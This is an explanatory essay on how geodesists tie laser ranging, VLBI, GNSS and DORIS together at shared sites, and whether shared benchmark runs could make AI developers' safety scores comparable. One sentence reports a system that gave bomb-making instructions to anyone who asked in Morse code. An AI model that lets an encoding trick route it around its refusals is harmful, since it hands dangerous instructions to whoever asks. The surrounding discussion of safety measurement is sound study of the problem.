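# Co-location ties in geodesy, and whether shared benchmark runs could make AI developers' safety scores comparable

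## What makes two independent measurements comparable?

Geodesy is the science of measuring the Earth's shape, gravity field, rotation and position in space. Geodesists record much of what they find as coordinates of points on the ground, and those coordinates have to agree across continents and decades. For example, global mean sea level rises by about 3.7 mm a year, and a tide gauge can contribute to that figure only if geodesists know how fast the land under it is rising or sinking, to within a fraction of a millimetre a year. No single kind of instrument is good enough for this, so geodesists use four kinds that work on different principles. To link them, they place instruments side by side at shared locations (co-location sites) and survey the short vectors between them (local ties).

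People who test AI models also use different instruments. Developers, government institutes and outside organisations test how often a model behaves dangerously, or whether it could help somebody do something dangerous, and they usually publish the result as a percentage. At present nobody can tell which of two developers' models is safer by comparing their percentages. Shared tests might make these scores comparable, as shared sites do for coordinates. Whether they could depends on what makes any two measurements comparable, a question geodesists have answered unusually explicitly.

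### Systems, frames and datums

A terrestrial reference system defines three axes that turn with the Earth, a point where they meet and a unit of length. A reference frame puts these definitions into practice as a list of real points with measured coordinates. The International Earth Rotation and Reference Systems Service (IERS) maintains the world's standard system, and its *Terrestrial reference systems and frames* (2019) treats the distinction between system and frame as fundamental because users only have access to the frame. The Global Geodetic Observing System (GGOS) describes the points as markers attached to the Earth's solid crust. The current list is the International Terrestrial Reference Frame of 2020 (ITRF2020), which *Comprehensive VLBI observations of Galileo satellites with the AuScope array* (2026) still describes as the latest version. It covers 1,835 stations at 1,243 sites,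 according to Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues (2023), in *ITRF2020*.

Suppose a station has the coordinates (6,378,000 m, 0, 0). To locate it, the reader must also know where the origin is, which way the axes point and how long the metre is. If the origin moves by 3 cm, every station's coordinates change by 3 cm. If the unit of length changes by one part per billion (1 ppb), the station's distance from the Earth's centre changes by about 6 mm, which is more than a year of sea-level rise. Neither change affects the angles between stations or the ratios of the distances between them, so the network keeps its shape.

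Seven numbers describe all the ways in which two sets of coordinates can differ while agreeing about shape: three shifts, three rotations and one change of scale. For small differences the conversion from frame 1 to frame 2 is

X₂ = X₁ + T + D·X₁ + R·X₁

where X₁ and X₂ are the coordinates of the same point in the two frames, T is the shift, D is the difference in scale and R is a matrix built from three small angles. Geodesists call this a Helmert transformation. Between modern solutions, the IERS puts the shifts at a few centimetres and the differences in scale and rotation at a few parts in a billion. Because the crust moves, each of the seven also needs a rate of change, which makes fourteen numbers in all. Choosing them fixes the frame's origin, scale and orientation, and an older edition of the same chapter, the IERS's *Conventional Terrestrial Reference System and Frame*, has a name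 for the choice: "datum definition".

Some of these numbers have to be chosen because the observations don't determine them. When an analyst computes station coordinates from observations alone, infinitely many sets of coordinates fit the data equally well, each a shifted, rotated or rescaled copy of the others. The analyst has to add outside information for exactly as many numbers as the observations leave undetermined. How many that is depends on the instrument.

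### What the four techniques measure

*Precise VLBI/GNSS ties with micro-VLBI* (2023) points out that all four techniques measure how long light or radio waves take to travel from an emitter to a receiver, or how fast that travel time changes. They differ in where the waves come from, and most of their strengths and weaknesses follow from that.

In satellite laser ranging (SLR), a telescope on the ground fires short laser pulses at a satellite fitted with reflectors and times the echo. The distance is half the round-trip time multiplied by the speed of light. A satellite orbits the Earth's centre of mass, so ranges from many stations locate those stations relative to that centre, which makes SLR the natural source for a frame's origin. SLR also provides scale, because the speed of light converts time into metres and the strength of the Earth's gravity links a satellite's orbital period to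 the size of its orbit. SLR's weak point is its network, since only about sixteen stations are really productive.

Very long baseline interferometry (VLBI) uses no satellites in its ordinary form. Radio telescopes thousands of kilometres apart record the same quasar, a bright and extremely distant galactic core, and analysts work out how much later the signal reached one telescope than the other. Leaving out corrections, the delay for telescopes at X₁ and X₂ is

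delay = (X₁ − X₂)·s / c

where s is the direction of the quasar and c the speed of light. Adding the same shift to both positions makes no difference, because it cancels in the subtraction. VLBI can therefore measure the vector between two telescopes superbly and still contain no information about where the centre of the Earth is. (An analyst working with VLBI alone has to supply all three components of the origin from outside.)

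VLBI gives scale, again through the speed of light, and direction relative to distant radio sources that hardly move. *Towards an Astronomical Use of New-Generation Geodetic Observations* (Pérez Díez, 2026) reports that the standard catalogue of these sources, the third International Celestial Reference Frame, contains 4,536 of them. No other technique can track the Earth's rotation angle against the distant sky over the long term. But the VLBI network is sparse. The VLBI observations behind ITRF2020 span 41 years and involve 154 stations at 117 sites, only 14 of them in the southern hemisphere.

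Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS and Galileo, determine a receiver's position by using radio waves to measure its distances to several satellites. Receivers are cheap, so there are many of them. Altamimi and colleagues kept 1,344 GNSS stations in ITRF2020. The stations record continuously, so their data show small site movements in detail. GNSS is hard to use for the origin, even though its satellites orbit the same centre of mass as the SLR ones, because the pressure of sunlight on the satellites is hard to model and errors in that model are difficult to separate from a displaced origin.

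The fourth technique is DORIS, short for Doppler Orbitography and Radiopositioning Integrated by Satellite. Ground beacons transmit radio signals, and receivers on satellites measure the change in frequency as the satellites pass over. DORIS beacons are spread over the globe more evenly than the other techniques' stations, but its coordinates are less precise and its scale is unreliable.

GGOS recommends combining the techniques because they complement one another well. ITRF2020 takes its origin from SLR and its scale from SLR and VLBI together. We know a VLBI telescope's position relative to the Earth's centre of mass only because surveyors have measured the vector from it to a neighbouring instrument of another kind.

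According to the IERS, no technique can observe the orientation of an Earth-fixed frame. Observations of quasars show how the Earth is turned in space at a given moment, but not which line on the crust should count as longitude zero. Geodesists therefore agree on an orientation and carry it over from each frame to the next. Coordinates are comparable even though orientation, one of the three properties they all depend on, is set by convention.

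### Models, tasks and safety scores

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), by Song, Xue and colleagues, lists research priorities for AI safety that came out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries. Its glossary defines an AI model as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. An AI system is a model plus the parts around it, such as content filters and a user interface.

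An evaluator (whoever runs the test) gives a model tasks, such as a request for instructions to make a poison or a programming job with an opportunity to cheat. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for turning the results into a number. The evaluator runs the model in a harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits used in the test. A grader, which may be a person, a simple program or another AI model, then marks each response as a pass or a failure. If the grader fails 6 responses out of 200, the evaluator reports a safety score of 3%.

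Some safety scores measure capability, which is what a model can do, such as whether it can write working malware when an expert coaxes it as hard as possible. Others measure propensity, which is how often a model does something it can do, such as writing malware for an ordinary user who asks. Song and colleagues want both measured because the likelihood of harm depends on both, and they consider the science of measuring either one immature. One of their examples is a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after its release. A test in plain English could have found a low failure rate for that system, and that rate would have been correct for plain English.

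Capability and propensity scores need different harnesses, because a capability test should push the model to its limit and a propensity test should resemble normal use. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with its much older GPT-2. GPT-5 performs better by any ordinary measure, but one might still judge it more dangerous because GPT-2 could not have designed a weapon.

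### Why developers' scores share no scale

Imagine that two developers report how often their models give harmful answers, and the figures are 3.0% and 6.4%. The whole gap could come from the graders. Suppose two graders score the same 1,000 responses, of which 50 are truly harmful. A lenient grader catches 30 of the 50 and raises no false alarms, which gives 3.0%. A stricter grader catches 45 and also flags 19 of the 950 harmless responses, which gives 6.4%. These numbers are invented, but graders do make such errors. When Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, they checked their AI grader against an expert on 30 items, and the two agreed exactly on 77%. They disagreed mostly where the expert inferred a meaning that the conversation did not state explicitly. Different tasks and different harnesses can produce gaps just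 as large.

The same authors reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks and found that 79 (38%) ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, an external regulation or a societal standard. They coded the benchmarks by hand and ask readers to treat exact counts as indications of a trend. The 38% is probably an overestimate of how many scores share a common basis, because benchmarks that follow different standards have different scales.

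Another 143 of the 210 (68%; the groups overlap) test single exchanges, in which the model receives one message and gives one reply. This arguably helps comparability, since a second evaluator can easily repeat a single exchange. But it hurts validity, meaning how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. People hold long conversations with these systems, and developers increasingly build them to act as agents that carry out many steps with little supervision.

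Comparability also depends on the unit. In 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a pass/fail rate, which counts every failure equally. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are in real use. They try this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, using request frequencies from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The last column below is calculated from their formula and inputs.

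| Type of request | Not refused in the benchmark | Requests per 100,000 real queries | Expected unrefused requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 50 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 140 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 790 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5,930 | 901 |

(For the last two rows, the paper gives values equivalent to 1,150 and 120, which do not follow from its inputs. The corrected figures make sexual content the largest category instead of violence.) The benchmark rates differ by a factor of nine and the expected numbers by a factor of about 800. The calculation is rough, because a typical query on one of these subjects is presumably milder than a benchmark prompt written to cause trouble, but it yields a quantity with a real unit.

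That unit may not suit a comparison of models. In the mental-health benchmark, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell short 12.5% of the time in scenarios about suicide attempts. But the estimated potential harm is about fourteen times as high for the OpenAI model, largely because it is assigned 59% of the relevant use and the Anthropic model 3%. Such an estimate reflects a product's share of use as much as the model's behaviour.

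Yu and colleagues contrast all this with temperature, where scales are comparable because they are anchored to physical reference points such as the freezing point of water. Anyone can put two thermometers of different construction into melting ice and then into boiling water, and use the readings to work out the two numbers that convert one scale to the other. Fahrenheit, for example, is Celsius times 1.8, plus 32. This shift and stretch is in effect a Helmert transformation with one dimension instead of three. Toxicity scores have no such reference points, so if a score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, nobody knows whether users meet half as much harm. Song and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI risk assessment in general, which they say needs more standardisation, repeatability and precision. They call for a metrology, or science of measurement, partly so that people can compare AI systems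 more reliably.

Judging by geodesy, the lack of a physical fixed point like melting ice may matter less than it seems to. (This parallel is an inference; Yu and colleagues make the comparison with the thermometer.) The orientation of the Earth's frame has no physical fixed point either, so geodesists adopt a common convention and use enough shared sites to pass it from one technique to another. Evaluators could likewise agree to call some fixed model's result zero, but they have no guarantee about the form of the conversion between their scores. In geodesy, converting between two error-free surveys of the same stations takes at most seven numbers. Two evaluation harnesses might differ by a simple shift, or one of them might make the first model look safer and the second more dangerous, in which case no single formula would convert one evaluator's scores into the other's.

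## How do geodesists tie laser ranging, VLBI and GNSS together at shared sites?

No two techniques measure the same points on the ground. If they did, an analyst could easily work out the seven numbers that convert one technique's coordinates into the other's by comparing the two lists. A laser telescope and a radio telescope can't stand in the same spot, so geodesists can at best put them a short walk apart and survey the offset between them.

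Wettzell, an observatory in the Bavarian Forest, is one of these shared sites. It has three radio telescopes for VLBI (the largest is 20 m across), two laser telescopes, several GNSS receivers and a DORIS beacon on a plot of about 300 by 150 m. Altamimi and colleagues count only six sites in ITRF2020 with all four techniques. The other five are Metsähovi in Finland, Badary in Russia, Hartebeesthoek in South Africa, Greenbelt in the United States and Yarragadee in Australia.

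GNSS gives coordinates for an antenna at Wettzell, and VLBI gives coordinates for a radio telescope nearby. If surveyors measure the vector from the antenna to the telescope, an analyst can add it to the GNSS coordinates to get a second set of coordinates for the telescope. Any difference between the two sets reflects the shift, rotation and scale between the GNSS and VLBI coordinate systems, as well as errors in the survey and in both techniques.

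### Finding a point that nobody can touch

A vector has to run between two definite points, so the international service for each technique defines a reference point for its instruments. For small antennas this is simple. Bergstrand and Schmid, in *Activities of the IERS Working Group on Site Survey and Co-location*, describe the GNSS point as preferably lying on the lowest horizontal surface that doesn't come off the antenna, and the DORIS point as the centre of a painted ring on the antenna's cover. (Published GNSS coordinates actually refer to a permanent marker close to the antenna, so someone also has to measure the offset between the two, to 1 mm or better.)

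A telescope's reference point is harder to locate, because the point has to stay still and nearly every part of the telescope moves as it follows an object. A typical telescope turns around a roughly vertical azimuth axis and tips up and down around an elevation axis. If the two axes cross, the reference point is where they meet. Often they don't cross, and on some telescopes they miss each other by many metres, so geodesists use the point on the azimuth axis nearest to the elevation axis. According to the ILRS, the service that coordinates laser ranging worldwide, this point on a laser telescope lies inside the mount, where surveyors can't put a survey target.

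Surveyors can still locate it by watching the telescope turn. Woods, in *Indirect Determination of the Invariant Reference Point (IVP) of SLR and VLBI*, sets out the method of Geoscience Australia, the agency that surveys the Australian observatories:

1. The surveyors attach targets to the telescope and measure their positions from several points on the ground.
2. They keep the elevation fixed and turn the telescope in azimuth, usually by 10 to 20 degrees at a time, measuring the targets again at each stop. Each target traces a circle around the azimuth axis.
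3. They keep the azimuth fixed and tip the telescope in steps, so that the targets trace circles around the elevation axis. They repeat this at other azimuths.
4. They fit a circle to each set of positions. A circle in space has seven parameters: three for its centre, three for the direction perpendicular to its plane and one for its radius.
5. The centres of all the circles around one axis lie on that axis. Once the surveyors have both axes, they can compute the reference point.

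Many telescopes can turn through only part of a circle, and it is hard to locate a circle's centre precisely from a short arc. Geoscience Australia therefore fits all the circles together by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared misfits, each weighted by its precision. The fit imposes conditions that must hold for any rigid telescope, such as that circles around the same axis lie in parallel planes and that each target stays at the same distance from the axis. It doesn't assume that the azimuth axis is exactly vertical, or that the two axes meet or are perpendicular.

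Some surveyors use simpler methods. Woods reports that Japanese surveyors follow a target through many orientations of the telescope and take the centre of the sphere on which it moves as the reference point. This method is exact only if the telescope's axes cross. Some American surveyors put a target at the approximate position of the axis, which gives inconsistent results if they misplace the target.

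Results from the circle method repeat well. Geoscience Australia surveyed the laser telescope at Yarragadee in 2003 and 2007, and the two surveys' positions for its reference point differ by 0.7 mm east-west, 1.1 mm north-south and 0.3 mm in height. This is good evidence that random error is small, but the comparison would not reveal an error that recurs in every survey. Woods mentions two possible sources of such error. Sagging under gravity changes the distance between the reference point and the receiver of the Hobart radio telescope by as much as 2 mm, and uncorrected thermal expansion can bias the height of a radio telescope's reference point by a similar amount. Two surveys at the same time of year could share most of the thermal error.

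Ties between GNSS and VLBI pose a different problem because surveyors work with light, while both of these techniques work with radio waves. Skeens, York and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Geodetic Data from GNSS-VLBI Co-Observation*, point out that an optical survey gives the positions of reflectors, and that a further model is needed to get from these to the reference points. They would rather measure the tie by radio, connecting a GNSS antenna to recording equipment so that it works as a tiny radio telescope beside the big one, and then computing the vector between the two from signals that both have received. *Precise VLBI/GNSS ties with micro-VLBI* reports a test of this set-up with a large radio telescope, which detected strong joint signals from radio galaxies and navigation satellites. Skeens and colleagues have since derived a preliminary tie vector this way, but ITRF2020 still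 relies on conventional surveys.

### From the survey to the tie file

Besides the reference points, surveyors measure a network of stable marks around the instruments, mostly with a total station, which measures angles and distances. For heights they use spirit levelling, in which they sight horizontally through a level onto graduated staffs. Levelling is precise and doesn't depend on the other measurements, so according to Altamimi and colleagues the vertical part of a tie is usually better than the horizontal parts. Fieldwork at Greenbelt ran from 25 March to 5 April 2024 (Jordan, Downey and Nicholson, 2024, *Foundation CORS Program Local Site Survey Report Greenbelt, Maryland, USA*), so one site can take nearly two weeks.

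The surveyors take more measurements than they need and adjust them by least squares to get one consistent set of coordinates with estimated uncertainties. The distances between these coordinates are very accurate, but the directions are local, and the combination needs vectors expressed in Earth-fixed axes. So the surveyors also observe some of their marks with GNSS, then shift and rotate the local network to fit the GNSS coordinates. In the Australian procedure they don't rescale the network, so the surveyed lengths don't change.

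Bergstrand and Schmid call this orientation the weakest link in most repeated surveys. They find that the length of a tie is often reproducible to within 1 mm, but its direction varies between surveys because disturbances in the GNSS observations rotate the whole local network. Woods likewise puts the precision of the local survey at about 1 mm and assumes an alignment error of about 3 mm. For example, if two GNSS marks are 100 m apart and GNSS places one of them 3 mm too far to the side, the network rotates by 3 mm per 100 m. The end of a 100 m tie is then off by 3 mm, and the end of a 30 m tie by 0.9 mm. Both ties still have the right length, so measuring the distance again would not reveal the error.

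The surveyors record their results in SINEX (Solution-Independent Exchange) format, which the technique services also use for station coordinates. A good tie file contains the coordinates of the reference points, the date of the survey and a variance-covariance matrix. The variances show how uncertain each coordinate is, and the covariances show how the errors are related. If the local network is slightly rotated, for example, the coordinates of every instrument at the site are wrong in a related way. Without the covariances, an analyst would treat these errors as independent and trust the agreement between them too much. The call for ITRF2020 data, which the IDS (the service for DORIS) passed on, asked for full covariances and a separate file for each survey. About 80% of the ties in ITRF2020 have full covariances, and only a few old ones lack a known date.

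The survey date matters because a tie can go out of date when repairs to a telescope's foundations or mechanical parts permanently move its reference point. Partly for this reason, Geoscience Australia recommends a new survey every two or three years. Elsewhere the gaps can be much longer. The ILRS's *Station Survey Reports* include surveys of Greenbelt from 2012 and 2024, and of the McDonald Observatory in Texas from 2013 and April 2026.

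### Why one shared site is not enough

Suppose that an analyst has an excellent tie at one site. This still isn't enough to convert one technique's coordinates into another's, which is easiest to see in one dimension. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

In a simplified example, the Earth is a straight line and techniques A and B share sites at 0, 2,000 and 5,000 km. At the second site, A's coordinate for its own instrument is 2,000,000.000 m, and surveyors find that B's instrument is 50.000 m further along. Adding this local tie to A's coordinate gives 2,000,050.000 m for B's instrument, but B's own coordinate for it is 2,000,050.006 m, which is 6 mm greater. The same calculation gives differences of 4 mm and 9 mm at the other two sites.

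In one dimension there are no rotations, so the two techniques can differ only by a shift T and a scale difference D:

difference = T + D·x

where x is the position of the site. A scale difference of 1 ppb adds 1 mm for every 1,000 km. With T in millimetres, D in ppb and x in thousands of kilometres, the site at 2,000 km gives

6 = T + 2D

This single equation has two unknowns. It would fit a shift of 6 mm with no scale difference, a shift of 4 mm with a scale difference of 1 ppb, or no shift with a scale difference of 3 ppb. These three solutions predict differences of 6, 10 and 18 mm at 6,000 km. A more accurate survey at the one site would not distinguish between them.

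Scale has no effect at the 0 km site, so the shift must be 4 mm, and the scale difference must be 1 ppb to account for the other 2 mm at 2,000 km. But two unknowns can always fit two readings perfectly, even if one reading is badly wrong, so the analyst needs a third site as a check. The solution predicts 4 + 5 = 9 mm at 5,000 km, which is what the analyst finds.

| Position of site | Difference B − A | Predicted with 4 mm and 1 ppb | Misfit |
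|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 4 mm | 4 mm | 0 |
| 2,000 km | 6 mm | 6 mm | 0 |
| 5,000 km | 9 mm | 9 mm | 0 |
| 6,000 km | 12 mm | 10 mm | 2 mm |

Now a fourth site opens at 6,000 km, where the difference is 12 mm instead of 10 mm. The 2 mm error could be in the tie, in A's coordinate or in B's coordinate, because the difference depends on all three.

An analyst who didn't notice the bad measurement and fitted all four sites by least squares with equal weights would get a shift of 3.7 mm and a scale difference of 1.24 ppb. The remaining misfits would be 0.3, −0.2, −0.9 and 0.8 mm. The largest is at 5,000 km, where nothing is wrong. With so few sites, one bad measurement changes the scale by a quarter and makes a good site look like the faulty one.

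In three dimensions, each tie gives three coordinate differences, and there are seven unknown parameters. Two sites give only six differences, and the analyst can't detect a rotation around the line joining them. Three sites give nine differences, which is enough for a solution if the sites don't lie on one line, but leaves only two to spare for checking. Ray and Altamimi estimated that nine well-chosen ties could at best align the VLBI and GPS frames to within 1 mm in each of the seven parameters.

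### The combination

The real calculation applies the same reasoning to thousands of solutions at once. According to *Combination of Station Positions and Velocities*, an IERS technical note, the inputs are the coordinates from each technique and the local ties. The calculation solves for the position and velocity of every station, and for the transformation between each input frame and the combined one.

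For one station in one technique's solution, Altamimi and colleagues use an equation that looks like this in slightly simplified notation:

P = X + (t − t₀)·V + (T + D·X + R·X) + (t − t₁)·(T′ + D′·X + R′·X) + Σⱼ [aⱼ·cos(ωⱼ(t − t₀)) + bⱼ·sin(ωⱼ(t − t₀))]

- P is the station's position at time t according to the technique.
- X is its position in the combined frame at a reference date t₀, which for ITRF2020 is the beginning of 2015, and V is its velocity.
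- T, D and R are the shift, scale difference and rotation of the Helmert transformation from the combined frame to the technique's frame.
- T′, D′ and R′ are the rates at which these change, and t₁ is the date for which T, D and R hold.
- The last term describes seasonal motion. The vectors aⱼ and bⱼ give its size in each direction, and ωⱼ is 2π divided by the period, which is one year for j = 1 and half a year for j = 2.

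A solution that covers a single day or week needs only the seven basic parameters. Analysts add the rates when they combine solutions that span many years. Stations near large earthquakes move at a changing rate for years afterwards, and analysts subtract this motion before combining the solutions.

This equation can't connect the techniques on its own. Suppose an analyst moves every VLBI station in the combined frame by 1 m and subtracts 1 m from T for every VLBI solution. The predicted values of P stay the same, so the VLBI data fit as well as before, although the telescopes are now a metre away from where they should be relative to everything else.

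The ties rule this out. If X₁ and X₂ are the positions of two instruments at a site, V₁ and V₂ are their velocities and L is the vector that surveyors measured between them at time t, then

L = X₂ − X₁ + (t − t₀)·(V₂ − V₁)

Moving all the VLBI stations by 1 m would now make every VLBI tie wrong by 1 m. The calculation treats the ties as observations with their own uncertainties, alongside the observations from the four techniques, and Bergstrand and Schmid describe them as effectively a fifth technique.

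The tie equation shows why velocities matter. If two neighbouring instruments seem to move apart by 0.7 mm a year, a tie from 2005 will be 7 mm out by 2015. This is a realistic figure, since the horizontal velocities from VLBI and SLR typically differ from those of neighbouring GNSS stations by about that much. Most of the difference can't be real if the instruments stand on the same stable ground. The analysts therefore add a constraint for neighbouring stations:

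V₁ = V₂ (within σ)

where σ is the difference they are prepared to tolerate. In ITRF2020 it starts at 0.1 mm a year between GNSS and SLR or VLBI, and at 1 mm a year between GNSS and DORIS. Where the data disagree too strongly, the analysts relax it. Under exact equality the last term of the tie equation would vanish, and a survey from any year could serve for all the others.

They constrain the seasonal motions in the same way, and there is decent evidence that the assumption is sound. In *A Review of Space Geodetic Technique Seasonal Displacements Based on ITRF2020 Results*, Collilieux, Altamimi and colleagues compared seasonal motion at 111 shared sites, using the longest GNSS record at each as the reference. Over 90% of the vertical motions from SLR, VLBI and DORIS agreed with GNSS to within three times the uncertainty. For north-south motion from DORIS, about a quarter of the stations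 fell outside that limit. Altamimi and colleagues also fitted curves of motion after earthquakes to GNSS data alone, and found that the same curves fit data from the other techniques at those sites. At Tsukuba in Japan, for example, the radio telescope followed the curve of the nearby GNSS antenna.

Polar motion also links the techniques, without any need for a local survey. The Earth's axis of rotation wanders by several metres relative to the crust, and all four techniques can track it. There is only one pole, so if two techniques give different positions for it, one frame is rotated relative to the other. In the combination, this helps to fix the rotations around the two axes that lie in the plane of the equator. Ray and Altamimi put the resulting precision at about 0.5 mm. The rotation around the polar axis still depends on the ties, because only VLBI supplies the Earth's rotation angle.

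Each observation is weighted by the inverse of its variance. Setting the weights takes some judgement. The techniques' stated uncertainties are too small, so Altamimi and colleagues enlarge them, by a factor of 2.6 for GNSS and 11.6 for VLBI. A further correction, largest for GNSS, allows for noise that persists over time. For the ties, they assume an uncertainty of at least 2 mm in each direction, down from 3 mm in the previous frame, ITRF2014, which gives a tie at that minimum 2.25 times as much weight as before. They chose 2 mm after testing values between 1 and 4 mm, because it gave more coherent results and better agreement between the ties and the techniques. This is a sensible way to choose, but it means the agreement in the finished frame is not entirely independent evidence that the ties are good.

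According to the ITRF2020 paper, the frame combines about 19,200 daily, weekly and single-session solutions, each with seven transformation parameters, for a total of more than 134,000. For earlier frames, analysts first condensed each technique's data into one long-term solution and then joined the four solutions with the ties. For ITRF2020 they did everything in a single step, and they confirmed that both methods give the same result if the weights are the same.

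The frame also gets regular updates now. Altamimi (2025), in *ITRF2020-u2024 is available on line*, announced one that extends the data to the start of 2025. Altamimi, Rebischung and colleagues (2026), in *ITRF2020 Updates*, say that each update takes about six months to compute and that they align it to the original ITRF2020, so users don't need to convert their coordinates. Other centres, including DGFI-TUM in Munich, run their own combinations. But DGFI-TUM's *DTRF2020-u2023 Input Data* shows that it uses the same four kinds of technique data, along with local ties provided for the same project. Comparing the centres' results therefore tests the analysis well but the surveys only weakly.

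### Why GNSS is the hub

Only about 10% of the 1,243 sites in ITRF2020 use more than one technique, and 101 of these have usable ties, ten more than for ITRF2014. Altamimi and colleagues also had the results of 32 new surveys.

Few sites link SLR, VLBI and DORIS directly to one another. SLR and DORIS share 12 sites, VLBI and DORIS 10, and SLR and VLBI only 8. Although three would be enough in principle, Altamimi and colleagues consider these numbers too small for a reliable combination. The one-dimensional example suggests why: with so few sites, a single bad tie can distort the result and be hard to find.

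GNSS fills the gap. Its antennas fit beside almost any telescope, and nearly all SLR and VLBI sites have one. ITRF2020 includes 253 tie vectors between GNSS and the other techniques, 77 of them to VLBI, 53 to SLR and 123 to DORIS. (Another 66 connect old and new beacons at sites that have only DORIS.)

This lets geodesists connect a laser telescope in one country with a radio telescope in another. They start at the laser telescope, add the tie to the GNSS antenna next to it, add the vector from that antenna to a second one beside the radio telescope, and add the tie to the radio telescope. The long middle vector comes from the GNSS network. If, to use invented numbers again, each tie is uncertain by 2 mm and the GNSS vector by 3 mm, and the errors are independent, the chain is uncertain by √(2² + 3² + 2²), or about 4 mm. Combining many such chains through different sites reduces the uncertainty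 of the overall transformation.

A hub doesn't need the right scale or origin. If SLR's scale is 0.5 ppb larger than GNSS's, and VLBI's is 0.7 ppb larger than GNSS's, then VLBI's is 0.2 ppb larger than SLR's, however wrong the GNSS scale is. The same holds for a displaced origin, because each technique has its own T, D and R in the combination. So GNSS can be a good link between SLR and VLBI even though ITRF2020 takes neither its origin nor its scale from GNSS.

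Errors at individual GNSS stations don't cancel like this, and the stations' recorded positions jump from time to time. In the GNSS records behind ITRF2020, Altamimi and colleagues found 2,939 breaks in position or velocity, or one every 6.4 years for an average station. Earthquakes caused 677. About half, 1,505, came from changes or faults in the equipment, so the coordinates moved although the ground did not. Another 566 have no known cause.

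After a jump, an antenna site has two sets of coordinates, and an analyst must decide which set the tie belongs to. Altamimi and colleagues attach it to the longest and most stable stretch of the record. This is reasonable, but the surveyors may have measured the tie during a different stretch. If a new antenna has raised the GNSS coordinate at Wettzell by 5 mm and the analyst picks the wrong stretch, the ties from that antenna to the radio and laser telescopes will all appear wrong by 5 mm, even if the surveyors made no mistake.

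## What fixes the frame's origin, scale and orientation?

An analyst can use local ties to work out how the techniques' coordinate systems differ, but not which one is right. In the one-dimensional example, the ties showed that B's coordinates equal A's plus 4 mm and 1 ppb. The analyst could correct B's coordinates to match A's zero point and unit, correct A's to match B's, or split the difference, and the ties would fit equally well in each case.

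The same is true in three dimensions. Moving the VLBI stations alone by 1 m would contradict the ties, but moving every station of every technique by 1 m would not, because the vector between two neighbours doesn't change when both move together. Enlarging the whole network by 1 ppb lengthens a 100 m tie by only 0.0001 mm, and a rotation that carries stations on the equator 3 cm eastwards moves one end of that tie relative to the other by at most 0.0005 mm. Both changes are far too small for surveyors to detect.

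The seven Helmert parameters and their rates therefore remain free, and the analyst has to settle all fourteen in some other way. (Test scores leave a similar freedom, because examiners can choose the zero and the unit of their scale.)

### Constraints that don't bend the network

Holding a few well-known stations at their old coordinates would impose more conditions than the frame needs. Three stations have nine coordinates, two more than the seven numbers needed for positions. The extra conditions would distort the network wherever the old coordinates were wrong.

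Minimum constraints avoid this by imposing exactly as many conditions as there are undetermined numbers. *Inner constraints for 3‐D survey networks* (2010) derives the seven conditions for an ordinary survey network. If the surveyors impose nothing else, the uncertainties they calculate reflect the network's geometry rather than an arbitrary choice of fixed points.

For a global frame, analysts choose a set of reference stations, fit a Helmert transformation between their old and new coordinates, and require all seven fitted parameters to be zero:

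(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(X_old − X_new) = 0

Here X_old and X_new are the two lists of coordinates, and the matrix A describes how each coordinate changes with each of the seven parameters. The left-hand side is the ordinary least-squares formula for those parameters.

In an invented example involving only shifts, three stations come out 5, 8 and 2 mm east of their old positions. The average is 5 mm, so the analyst moves the whole network 5 mm west. This leaves differences of 0, 3 and −3 mm, which average to zero, and keeps the stations' new positions relative to one another. Holding all three at their old coordinates would have erased the 3 mm differences even if they were real.

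Minimum constraints of this kind take the datum from an older frame, whereas internal constraints, which Altamimi and colleagues introduced with the 2005 frame, take it from the new data. Each weekly SLR solution is shifted relative to the combined frame by an amount that varies from week to week. The analyst fits a straight line to these shifts and requires it to have zero slope and to equal zero at a reference date. A single week can still be several millimetres off, but over the long run the combined frame has the same origin as SLR.

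*The Choice of Reference System in ITRF Formulation* (Altamimi and Dermanis, 2012) also studies the option of using kinematic constraints, which select the reference system in which the stations appear to move as little as possible.

### The choices in ITRF2020

**Origin.** ITRF2020's origin has no shift relative to the long-term SLR origin at the start of 2015, and no drift relative to it over 1993–2020. To judge how accurate this origin is, Altamimi and colleagues compared it with the origins of the three previous frames and found that all of them lie roughly within a sphere 5 mm across. But the earlier frames also took their origins from SLR, so the comparison can't reveal an error common to all SLR data. DORIS provides a more independent check. Its long-term origin is about 6 mm from SLR's, mostly along the Earth's axis, where DORIS is weakest.

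Defining the frame also means choosing whether its origin follows the Earth's centre of mass or the geometric centre of its surface. As air and water move around the planet, the surface as a whole shifts relative to the centre of mass, by up to 3.5 mm either way along one axis over a year. ITRF2020's basic coordinates describe steady motion, so their origin follows the centre of mass only in the long run. Users can add seasonal motion relative to the centre of mass, which suits computing satellite orbits, or relative to the geometric centre of the surface, which suits studying how the surface deforms.

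The analysts set the frame's scale by averaging the scales from SLR and VLBI. They used SLR's weekly solutions from late 1997 onwards, because the earlier ones had an unexplained offset. They used VLBI sessions from before late 2013, when VLBI's scale seemed to begin drifting, and only those whose telescopes enclosed a volume of more than 10¹⁹ m³, about 1% of the Earth's. They fitted one line to the differences between SLR's scale and the combined frame's, and another to VLBI's differences, and required the two lines to add up to zero. As a result, SLR's scale is 0.075 ppb below the frame's and VLBI's is the same amount above it.

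The two techniques therefore agree to 0.15 ppb, or 1 mm at the Earth's surface. In ITRF2014 they differed by 1.39 ppb, or nearly 9 mm. Selecting the data explains only a little of this improvement, because the full records would differ by 0.3 ppb in 2015, with a drift of 0.03 ppb a year. A larger part probably comes from the laser ranging service's first systematic effort to estimate constant errors in each station's measured distances. Such errors can change SLR's scale by as much as 1 ppb.

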